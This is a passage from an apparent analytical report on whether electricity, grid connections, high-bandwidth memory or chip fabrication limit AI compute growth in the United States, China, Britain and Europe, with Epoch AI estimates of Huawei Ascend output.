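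Since August, the main obstacle in Texas has been political. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data centre connections until the state had audited the projects (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero and, according to Interconnection.fyi, would not let new large loads switch on in the meantime. In September ERCOT told utilities which projects it had conditionally included in the batch (ERCOT, 2026). Its target for finishing the audit is December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

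### PJM is short of power plants

PJM does not have enough power plants for the demand it expects. It holds auctions to pay plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a later year. EUCI's *Facing economic, capacity and regulatory pressures, PJM offers new policies* reports that the July 2026 auction secured 138 gigawatts for $16.4 billion and fell 6.8 gigawatts short. That is about $325 per megawatt per day, the highest price the rules allowed. The price for 2024–2025 was $28.92.

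The capped price understates the shortage. Without the cap, the price would have risen until enough owners offered plants or enough customers cut back. Instead, the auction secured fewer gigawatts than needed. Higher prices could not have produced many new plants in time. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, on the previous auction, concludes that even if the power plant queue cleared faster, plants would still take time to permit and build.

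PJM forecasts that peak demand will rise by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030 and that data centres will account for roughly 30 of those, according to POWER Magazine. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* gives a ten-year forecast in which the summer peak rises by nearly 66 gigawatts. Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* puts the region's expected shortfall at 24 gigawatts by 2030.

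These figures are forecasts of demand, so they are not directly comparable with the 474 gigawatts of applications in Texas. But they partly depend on the same kind of requests, and PJM has said it needs better information about data centres to avoid counting them twice. The 6.8 gigawatt shortfall is less than 5% of the capacity PJM wanted to buy, so correcting a fairly small overestimate of demand could eliminate it. Eliminating the 24 gigawatts expected by 2030 would require a much larger correction.

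### The case that power binds

*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the strongest position, arguing that "power supply, not silicon" now limits how quickly companies can deploy new AI compute. Its main reason is that shrinking transistors no longer automatically makes chips more efficient, while AI systems run thousands of chips for weeks at a time. It lists slow grid connections and shortages of transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits) among the bottlenecks.

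CSIS shows that electricity matters but doesn't compare the power shortage with the chip shortage. It relies partly on a statement by ASML, which makes lithography machines, that energy use "could" set a ceiling on training. Works in Progress quotes the heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI saying that power limits them. They know their companies' problems well, but they also want governments to approve power projects faster, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was speaking to Congress when he said it.

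Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. He did not say how many chips, and construction problems can delay a building as well as a lack of electricity. He made the remark before logic dies became scarce in 2026.

Electrical equipment can delay a site that already has permission to connect, but these waits overlap, so a two-year wait for a transformer adds no delay if the power line takes three years. Gas turbine shortages are a more serious problem because developers want turbines as a substitute for the grid. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that developers withdrew about 35% of the gas projects proposed to a $9 billion Texas fund, citing turbine shortages among other reasons. Even so, ERCOT's *Interconnection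 and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) found that all 18 projects in the fund in March, totalling just over 7 gigawatts, were advancing.

### Getting round the grid

When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. Instead of waiting for the utility to upgrade the connection, xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. It planned to keep them as backup after the upgrade.

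Many developers now want to generate their own power. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that developers will build more than 40 gigawatts of data centres with their own generation, and a count by another firm, Halcyon, of 28 gigawatts of gas plants under development for this purpose. Both totals need discounting. Majkut and colleagues warn that many of the gas plants may never reach the final stages of development, and a shortage of turbines could slow the rest.

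On-site gas power is evidence both for and against the view that electricity is the limit. Companies would not pay for their own power stations if the grid could serve them promptly. But once those stations are running, the grid no longer sets the limit and its delays only make electricity more expensive.

A cheaper way to avoid a long wait for grid power is to accept a connection without guaranteed supply. Engineers design grids for a few hours of extreme demand each year, and much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data centre that can switch off during those few hours may not need to wait for new lines or power plants. If it switched off for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 1% of its running time, much less than it would lose by waiting a year for guaranteed supply.

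PJM has proposed something similar. New large loads without their own capacity could still connect, but they would have to cut their use during a shortage. PJM (2026) also decided in January to offer a faster track to customers who bring new generation. Few other operators have adopted flexible connections. Majkut and colleagues name the Southwest Power Pool, which serves part of the central United States, as the furthest ahead. Federal orders of June 2026 are pushing the others to follow.

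The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) judges that energy is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing before 2030, which also counts against the strong view. But this judgement concerns the biggest training runs, which can keep growing even if a power shortage lowers the country's total.

### A month's delay or a year's electricity

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year, at $60 per megawatt-hour, pays

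1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.53 billion.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. If the chips stay useful for five years, which is a rough guess, that comes to about $6.7 billion per gigawatt each year. Electricity adds about 8% to that, so doubling its price would raise the total yearly cost by only 7%.

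PJM's high auction price does little to limit AI growth. At $325 per megawatt per day, a one-gigawatt customer would pay about $120 million a year for capacity, which is very little for an AI developer, though it would be a lot for a steelworks.

Delay costs a developer far more than expensive electricity. At $6.7 billion a year, a finished one-gigawatt site that sits idle for a month wastes about $560 million, slightly more than its electricity bill for a year. So a developer who pays twice the normal price for power from on-site gas turbines recovers the first year's extra cost if the turbines bring the opening forward by a month.

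Patel reports that BNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the Texas pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $0.3 billion per gigawatt. That is fairly low, possibly because developers who expect a delay can postpone buying chips, which account for much of the cost. Postponing the purchase saves them money, but the country's compute is still delayed.

### Where and when electricity is the limit

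Chips were probably a tighter limit than electricity for the United States as a whole in 2026. If electricity had been tighter, unsold AI chips would probably have piled up and their makers would probably have cut memory orders. Instead, memory was sold out, and TSMC could not meet even its own cautious estimate of demand. High rents for AI chips do not show which limit was tighter, because the rent also covers a building and electricity, and a shortage of any of the three would raise it.

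Electricity could become the tighter limit between 2028 and 2030. New memory and logic factories are due to open from 2027, which would loosen the limit on chips. If the amount of compute sold each year keeps growing about 2.5-fold annually and computation per watt keeps improving by about 40% a year, each year's new chips will need about 80% more electricity than the previous year's. Grid operators that take several years to study and build a connection cannot keep up, so growth would depend on flexible connections and on-site gas power.

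In Texas, the limits until the end of 2027 are permission to connect to the grid and the wires to carry the power. Batch Zero allocates capacity only from 2028, so growth before then has to come mainly from already approved projects and sites with their own generation. The amount of growth depends heavily on what the state does after the audit. From 2028, Texas may also run short of generation.

In PJM's region, guaranteed power will probably be scarce until at least 2030, and a developer who insists on it may have to wait for a new power plant. Developers who supply their own power or agree to switch off at times can start sooner, if local governments let them build. In September 2026, DCD reported that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new applications.

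Developers turned away in Virginia or Texas can build in other states, so electricity limits growth less nationally than in either state. Moving still delays them, because the new site has to begin its own grid-connection studies. If utilities and manufacturers invest now, neither the grid nor the supply of turbines need limit growth after 2030. They may hesitate, because they cannot tell which of the data centres in the queue will be built.

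## What limits China?

China's AI developers are short of chips, and in 2026 the country's chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei, which designs most Chinese AI chips, can get enough logic dies but not enough HBM to go with them. By 2028 HBM should be less scarce, and the low performance of each chip will limit China about as much as the memory shortage. Electricity is a smaller problem than either.

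### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached this figure by counting memory, because each version of the chip gets its memory from different sources.

Half of the total, 750,000 chips, are Ascend 950PRs. These don't use HBM. Their memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, already produces in large quantities. Another 430,000 are Ascend 910Cs, the 2025 model, which use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US export controls or got from smugglers in 2025. The Ascend 950DT needs faster HBM than most of the stockpile contains. CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply enough for 240,000 of these, and smugglers can supply enough for perhaps 80,000 more.

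Epoch AI converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A 950 equals about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s add up to about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The published total is 880,000, which leaves 340,000 for the 910Cs, or 0.8 each. The 910C is older but scores higher because it has bigger logic dies, and because it has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI has to compare it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers.

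| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese DRAM, no HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Estimated the same way, Nvidia's output will be 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI puts the highest plausible figure at 6%.

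The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. But the conclusion hardly depends on them, because Huawei's share would fall only to about 3% without any smuggled memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put its share at about 4%.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce, so adding Cambricon and the others would bring the national total to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. China also imports some Nvidia H200 chips. Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than Nvidia chips with the same H100-equivalent rating, because the rating measures theoretical speed and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

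### What Chinese HBM alone would allow

The foreign stockpile will probably run out in 2026. Epoch AI therefore also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM and nothing else.

Epoch AI started from estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Because CXMT's lines are expanding so fast, this delay and the use of year-end figures together cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI then assumed Huawei would get everything XMC makes and 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, with its share of CXMT's output falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

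The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

Nvidia's compute / Huawei's compute = (Nvidia's usable HBM / Huawei's usable HBM) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte / Huawei's compute per gigabyte).

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
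| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The 200-fold gap can mislead because it leaves out the 750,000 chips that use Chinese memory other than HBM. With those included, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2026. That is about 2% of Nvidia's output, a gap of less than 50-fold.

The table shows that if Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, the gap in 2026 would shrink from nearly 200 times to 2.7 times, but in 2028 Huawei would still be nine times behind. By then, CXMT and XMC will have more production lines and waste fewer wafers, while Nvidia will have moved to Rubin Ultra, a chip that does far more calculation with each gigabyte of memory.

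Epoch AI still assumes that HBM will set the number of chips Huawei can make in 2028, so memory remains the binding constraint in the strict sense. But by then, each gigabyte China adds will yield about a ninth of the compute that Nvidia gets from a gigabyte.

The factor of nine is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory Rubin Ultra will carry. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, whereas TrendForce expected 384. With 384, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same amount of HBM, so its advantage per gigabyte would fall to about six times if nearly all its output were Rubin Ultra. The total gap would then be closer to 70 times than 100. Across its range of assumptions, Epoch AI estimates a total gap of at least 20 times.

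Huawei looks better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the logic die. Measured by bandwidth, its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth often matters more than calculating speed when a trained model answers users, so China is probably at less of a disadvantage in running models than in training them.

Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case in which China's HBM lines grow 18-fold between the end of 2026 and 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

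### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far behind Micron. But at the end of 2025, CXMT was using only about 2% of its wafers for HBM.

One reason is that most of CXMT's HBM fails. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the DRAM dies for its older HBM3 work and that about 70% of the output survives stacking, so only a quarter is usable. For the newer HBM3E, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports yields of 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and says that the chips perform more like HBM3. CXMT should reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but at a 25% yield those would produce no more usable memory than about 11,000 wafers at SK Hynix.

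The other reason is that CXMT, like its foreign rivals, earns more from a wafer of ordinary DRAM than from a wafer of HBM. Its operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. By September it had reported a profit of 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion), according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). The prospectus for its Shanghai share sale did not mention HBM. The global memory shortage therefore hurts China's AI industry both by making foreign HBM harder to get and by giving the main domestic supplier a good reason to make ordinary memory instead.

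Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and they already account for that in their forecast of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028. I would not be surprised if the forecast proved too high or too low, since it depends on politics as well as engineering.

By late 2026 the shortage was pushing up prices. Huawei raised its quote for the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which an Nvidia B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. The report relies on anonymous sources, but it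 is consistent with the price rises.

### The ceiling on logic dies

Export controls stop SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its older machines use light with too long a wavelength to draw the finest patterns in one pass, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes until at least 2030.

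SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, and TSMC is improving its processes too, so the gap will stay at roughly two to one.

Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. If denser transistors provide a factor of 1.2, larger dies, more dies in each package and better designs have to provide the other 3.3. Larger dies are risky because defects land at random across a wafer, and the share of dies without one falls exponentially with area:

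yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area).

If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, then at the same defect rate 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, 18% of 665 mm² dies and 12% of 800 mm² dies. The lower yield on larger dies probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. The Council on Foreign Relations says the drop in performance may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips at scale.

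SMIC seems able to make enough of the smaller dies. A standard wafer holds about 140 of them, so at a 35% yield it provides about 25 two-die chips, and making 1.5 million chips a year takes about 5,000 wafers a month. Even at a 10% yield, that would take only about 18,000. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* projects that SMIC will produce 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips and other designers' AI chips take some of these, but the remaining capacity is more than enough.

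So SMIC limits how good each chip is more than how many Huawei can make. That could change if Huawei tried to save HBM by pairing each gigabyte with more logic. Huawei would then need many more wafers, and SMIC's output could become the limit.

### Ways round the shortage

The 950PR chip is Huawei's most important workaround so far. A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, doing many calculations for each byte fetched from memory. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and has to reread its parameters from memory for every piece. Prefill therefore tolerates slow memory much better than decode does. Huawei sells the 950PR, which has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, for prefill, and saves its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which has 4 terabytes per second.

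This makes the HBM supply go further but cannot replace HBM, because every answer needs both stages. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no more chips of this kind, though the company could change those plans if HBM remains scarce.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data-pin density of the chips its Korean rivals mass-produce. More pins could make up for slower memory dies, but someone still has to manufacture the stacks. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

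Another approach is to link weak chips into very large systems. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 chips, and its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link 8,192. At that size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Nearby chips still communicate quickly, but data for distant chips must cross shared links that may be congested.

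How well this works depends on the model and the software. Many large models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. Engineers can spread the experts over thousands of chips, and the messages between them are small, which suits Huawei's design. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the network. Customers want these systems. Huawei had installed more than 1,000 of the 384-chip generation by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*.

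Linking chips helps a developer get more out of them and can allow training runs that would not fit on a smaller system. But it does not increase the number of chips, so it does not relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to get around SMIC's density limit by stacking one logic die on top of another. Huawei reports a 54% density gain on a 2026 phone chip. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and give off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser dies.

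### What developers have done with Chinese chips

Chinese developers have trained serious models on domestic hardware. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. This is a change from earlier years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers used Western hardware for over 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024.

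It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026. DeepSeek said that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, but a model can run well on one kind of chip after training on another. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, but the run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

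The largest domestic project is Z.ai's data centre. Bloomberg reported on 20 July 2026 that Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site equipped only with Chinese chips and had begun using part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* notes that Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person. That person also said Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

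The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 15 megawatts, a small fraction of a gigawatt. A gigawatt could power about 650,000 chips, more than 40% of Huawei's 2026 output. At $20,000 to $37,000 each, that many chips would cost $13–24 billion. Z.ai has raised billions of dollars on the stock market and hopes for annual revenue of about $1 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), so it probably could not have afforded to fill the site.

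If the report is right, Z.ai has a building with power that still needs chips. Data centres always fill up in stages, but we would also expect this in a country where chips are scarcer than electricity.

Chinese models have stayed competitive despite the shortage of compute, but the shortage evidently limits how many people can use them. In July 2026 the developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which 凤凰网科技 describes as a challenger to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it did not have enough compute to serve them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers now treat the shortage as something to manage, and that part of the burden is the time engineers spend adapting models to domestic chips.

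### Is electricity plentiful?

China adds far more generating capacity than any other country. Official statistics show that it added about 430 gigawatts in 2024, equal to about a third of total US capacity. About 277 gigawatts of this were solar and 80 were wind. Chinese solar farms produce about 14% of their maximum output on average and wind farms about 24%, so the new ones would supply around 57 gigawatts averaged over a year. Average electricity demand rose by about 72 gigawatts. Other plants had to cover the difference, so the new capacity was not simply spare power for AI.

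AI accounts for little of the growth in China's electricity demand. At 1.5 kilowatts each, Huawei's 1.5 million chips need a little over 2 gigawatts before cooling, about 3% of the increase in demand in 2024. The government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, which would pay for about 9 gigawatts at the $33 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's site in Texas costs. China's grid can absorb this, since it adds 72 gigawatts of average demand in a year.

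Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, several times what it expected all the world's data centres to need. Individual provinces can still run short, however. In August 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan so badly that the province shut factories for days, even though other provinces had power.

The location of China's electricity is a bigger difficulty than the quantity. Much of the wind and solar power is in the north and west, while most customers live in the east. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards hubs in provinces such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. AI suits this policy better than most computing does, because a network delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters in training, or to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to reply. China Unicom has built a $390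 million data centre in the western province of Qinghai using only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (2025). These sites still need coal plants, batteries or long power lines for the hours when there is too little sun or wind.

Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated that the CloudMatrix 384 needs more than twice as much power per calculation as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips used 30–50% more electricity than the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, to produce the same amount of text. Some provinces had responded by cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips.

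Developers can afford the extra electricity because, as in the United States, it costs little compared with the chips. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1.5-kilowatt chip uses about $790 of electricity a year, while a $37,000 chip that lasts five years costs about $7,400 a year.

Power could become a constraint if China solved its other problems. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with chips like this year's Ascends, Huawei would have to make about 39 million, which would draw nearly 60 gigawatts, most of a year's growth in China's power demand. Nvidia says that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, and SMIC's processes are improving slowly, so matching Nvidia would take even more power in later years. For now, Huawei has enough memory for about 1.5 million of the 39 million chips.

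## What limits Europe, the Gulf states and the rest of Asia?

The United States and China have taken about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Nearly all of these countries import finished AI chips with the memory already inside, so the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) raises prices and delays deliveries for them all in much the same way. They differ in how far electricity, permission to import chips, and money limit them.

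Electricity is the likely limit in Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan, while the Gulf states depend on US permission to import chips. Europe as a whole probably lacks investment more than it lacks electricity.

### Britain's connection queue

In Great Britain, where peak demand is 45 gigawatts, the queue for new electricity demand tripled from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, attributes about 73 gigawatts of this to roughly 315 data centre projects.

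As in Texas, a place in the queue costs little and can be valuable. Land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so some firms collect such sites to resell, and one sale can pay for a whole portfolio. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers switched at least 9 gigawatts of requests from batteries to data centres. Ofgem calculates that building all 73 gigawatts would cost £693 billion, about 23% of Britain's GDP.

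Ofgem wants developers of data centres above 40 megawatts to put up a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, several times the $50,000 that Texas asks for. They would get it back when the site switches on and lose it if they drop out. A firm that held ten 100-megawatt sites in the hope of selling one would have to put up between £240 million and £710 million, and would lose most of it when it dropped the other nine. A firm that builds what it applied for would lose only the cost of tying up the money. Ofgem admits that developers who have already posted the deposit have less reason to leave the queue, so it also proposes regular checks that they have a credible customer, have ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive and can finance the project.

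HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. The country has about 2 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). But 6 gigawatts is only 8% of the data centre capacity queuing for a grid connection, so more than nine tenths of the queue could drop out without endangering the target. The difficulty is connecting the right projects in time. The covenant offers "strategic" projects a faster connection if they pass tests on energy costs, local investment and the environment, and it will let a few of them generate their own power while they wait.

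Britain has already lost at least one large project to delays in getting power. Microsoft pulled out of a planned AI data centre in Essex after the delays threatened its timetable, according to Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*. Grid connections are therefore the likely limit for British projects that have a customer, but it is much less clear how many projects have one.

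### Ireland, the Netherlands and Frankfurt

Ireland is the clearest case of an electricity limit in Europe. Data centres used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could raise that to 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. In 2021 the regulator told grid operators to connect a data centre only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, by the law firm William Fry, calls the result a de facto moratorium.

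New rules in December 2025 reopened Ireland's grid to data centres on demanding terms. *New Connection Policy for Data Centres in Ireland* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes them. A data centre of roughly 10 megawatts or more must provide power plants or storage, on the site or electrically close to it, with enough output to match the most it can draw from the grid. The rules count only the output that operators can rely on in a shortage. A 100-megawatt data centre therefore needs more than 100 megawatts of equipment, and a lot more if it uses batteries, because they run down. The data centre cannot run at full capacity until this equipment is working. Within six years, it must also cover 80% of its annual electricity use with new Irish renewable power.

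Under these rules, developers no longer have to wait for somebody else to build power stations, but they need their own, and gas turbines are scarce everywhere. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that grid operators must also consider whether the site is in an area that is short of electricity. They can still refuse the site. An early survey by the grid companies suggested that data centres might want another 5.8 gigawatts, compared with the whole country's peak demand of roughly 6 gigawatts.

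The Dutch grid is so congested that almost 12,000 businesses were waiting for a connection in 2025, according to Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid companies. Most of them have nothing to do with AI. Since 2024 the government has also banned new data centres above 70 megawatts and 10 hectares, except in two areas in the north. Removing the congestion would therefore not be enough to allow large AI sites in most of the country.

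Frankfurt has Germany's largest cluster of data centres. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that a grid connection takes seven to ten years on average in Europe's main data centre hubs, which include Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London, Paris and Dublin. These hubs grew up around banks and internet exchanges, but AI training can be done elsewhere, so a shortage of connections in Frankfurt is weak evidence of a shortage across Germany, and weaker evidence of one across Europe.

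### Does the grid explain Europe's small share of compute?

Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. But Fudan University puts Europe's share of the world's data-centre electricity use at about 15%. The grid is therefore probably not the main reason for Europe's small share of AI compute, because a grid shortage would limit ordinary data centres too.

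By a rough calculation, little of this electricity goes to AI. Data centres worldwide consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so Europe's 15% averages 7 gigawatts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Europe's 5% would be about 850,000 H100s, which need little more than 1 gigawatt. The gap is partly because Europe connected many of its data centres before the queues formed, and an operator can't simply replace a bank's servers with AI chips. Even so, the grid is unlikely to be the only reason for Europe's small share of AI compute.

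France's electricity surplus makes it even harder to argue that a lack of power limits AI growth in Europe. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to its grid operator RTE. That is an average of 10 gigawatts, much of it nuclear, and about ten times what all of Europe's AI chips would need by the estimate above. Connecting a large site takes time in France too, and the surplus is smaller on cold winter evenings. But if AI companies couldn't find enough electricity elsewhere in Europe, they should have rushed to France years ago, and they have announced most of their large projects there only since early 2025.

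*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, names a lack of European capital as a main cause of Europe's lag in advanced AI. It also lists three bottlenecks that make it hard to train the largest models at one site: slow power infrastructure, a small and scattered stock of chips, and the difficulty of getting governments to agree.

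Capital matters so much because the sums are large. Britain's target of 6 gigawatts would cost about $200 billion, including the chips, at the $33 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's Texas site costs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute this year, which is more than $200 billion every four months. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute. Because chips are sold out, a European company has to outbid them for every chip it buys.

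Weak demand is a separate explanation. The smallest-ceiling model assumes that companies want as much compute as the inputs allow. If they want less, none of the inputs is the limit, and more chips or faster grid connections would not help. The European think tank interface makes this argument about the European Union's plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", publicly supported data centres with around 100,000 chips each. It thinks the plan assumes a shortage of compute, when its success will depend on finding customers. A gigafactory could serve one or two very large users, as American data centres do, or many small ones, but Europe has few AI developers big enough for the first approach.

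The evidence on British demand conflicts. Koopman reports research by Science Works, which found that only 13% of planned data centre capacity is under construction and that more than two fifths has no announced tenant. Alexander (2026) finds in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom* that much of the existing capacity is unused. But the property firm Savills (2026) reports that the vacancy rate fell from 27% in 2016 to 8% in early 2026, and that tenants increasingly sign leases well before a building is finished. Savills earns money from a busy property market, and Alexander openly criticises the industry.

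Both could be right, because customers can rent space and power that they do not yet use. Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity. If the country uses around 300 terawatt-hours a year, they draw a little under 1 gigawatt on average, less than half of their 2 gigawatts of capacity. Operators always keep some capacity in reserve, but buildings that already have a grid connection seem to have room for more servers. Older halls may not be able to cool AI chips, though, so this is weaker evidence about AI than about data centres in general.

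High electricity prices discourage investors too. Clark and colleagues cite a finding that power for a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and more than elsewhere in Europe. If that means $240 per megawatt-hour instead of $60, a one-gigawatt site costs an extra $1.6 billion a year to run, which raises its total yearly cost by about 22%. That increases the cost of each unit of computing about as much as leaving the site idle for two months a year. A developer who can train a model anywhere probably won't pay that, though a company that needs its data in Britain may.

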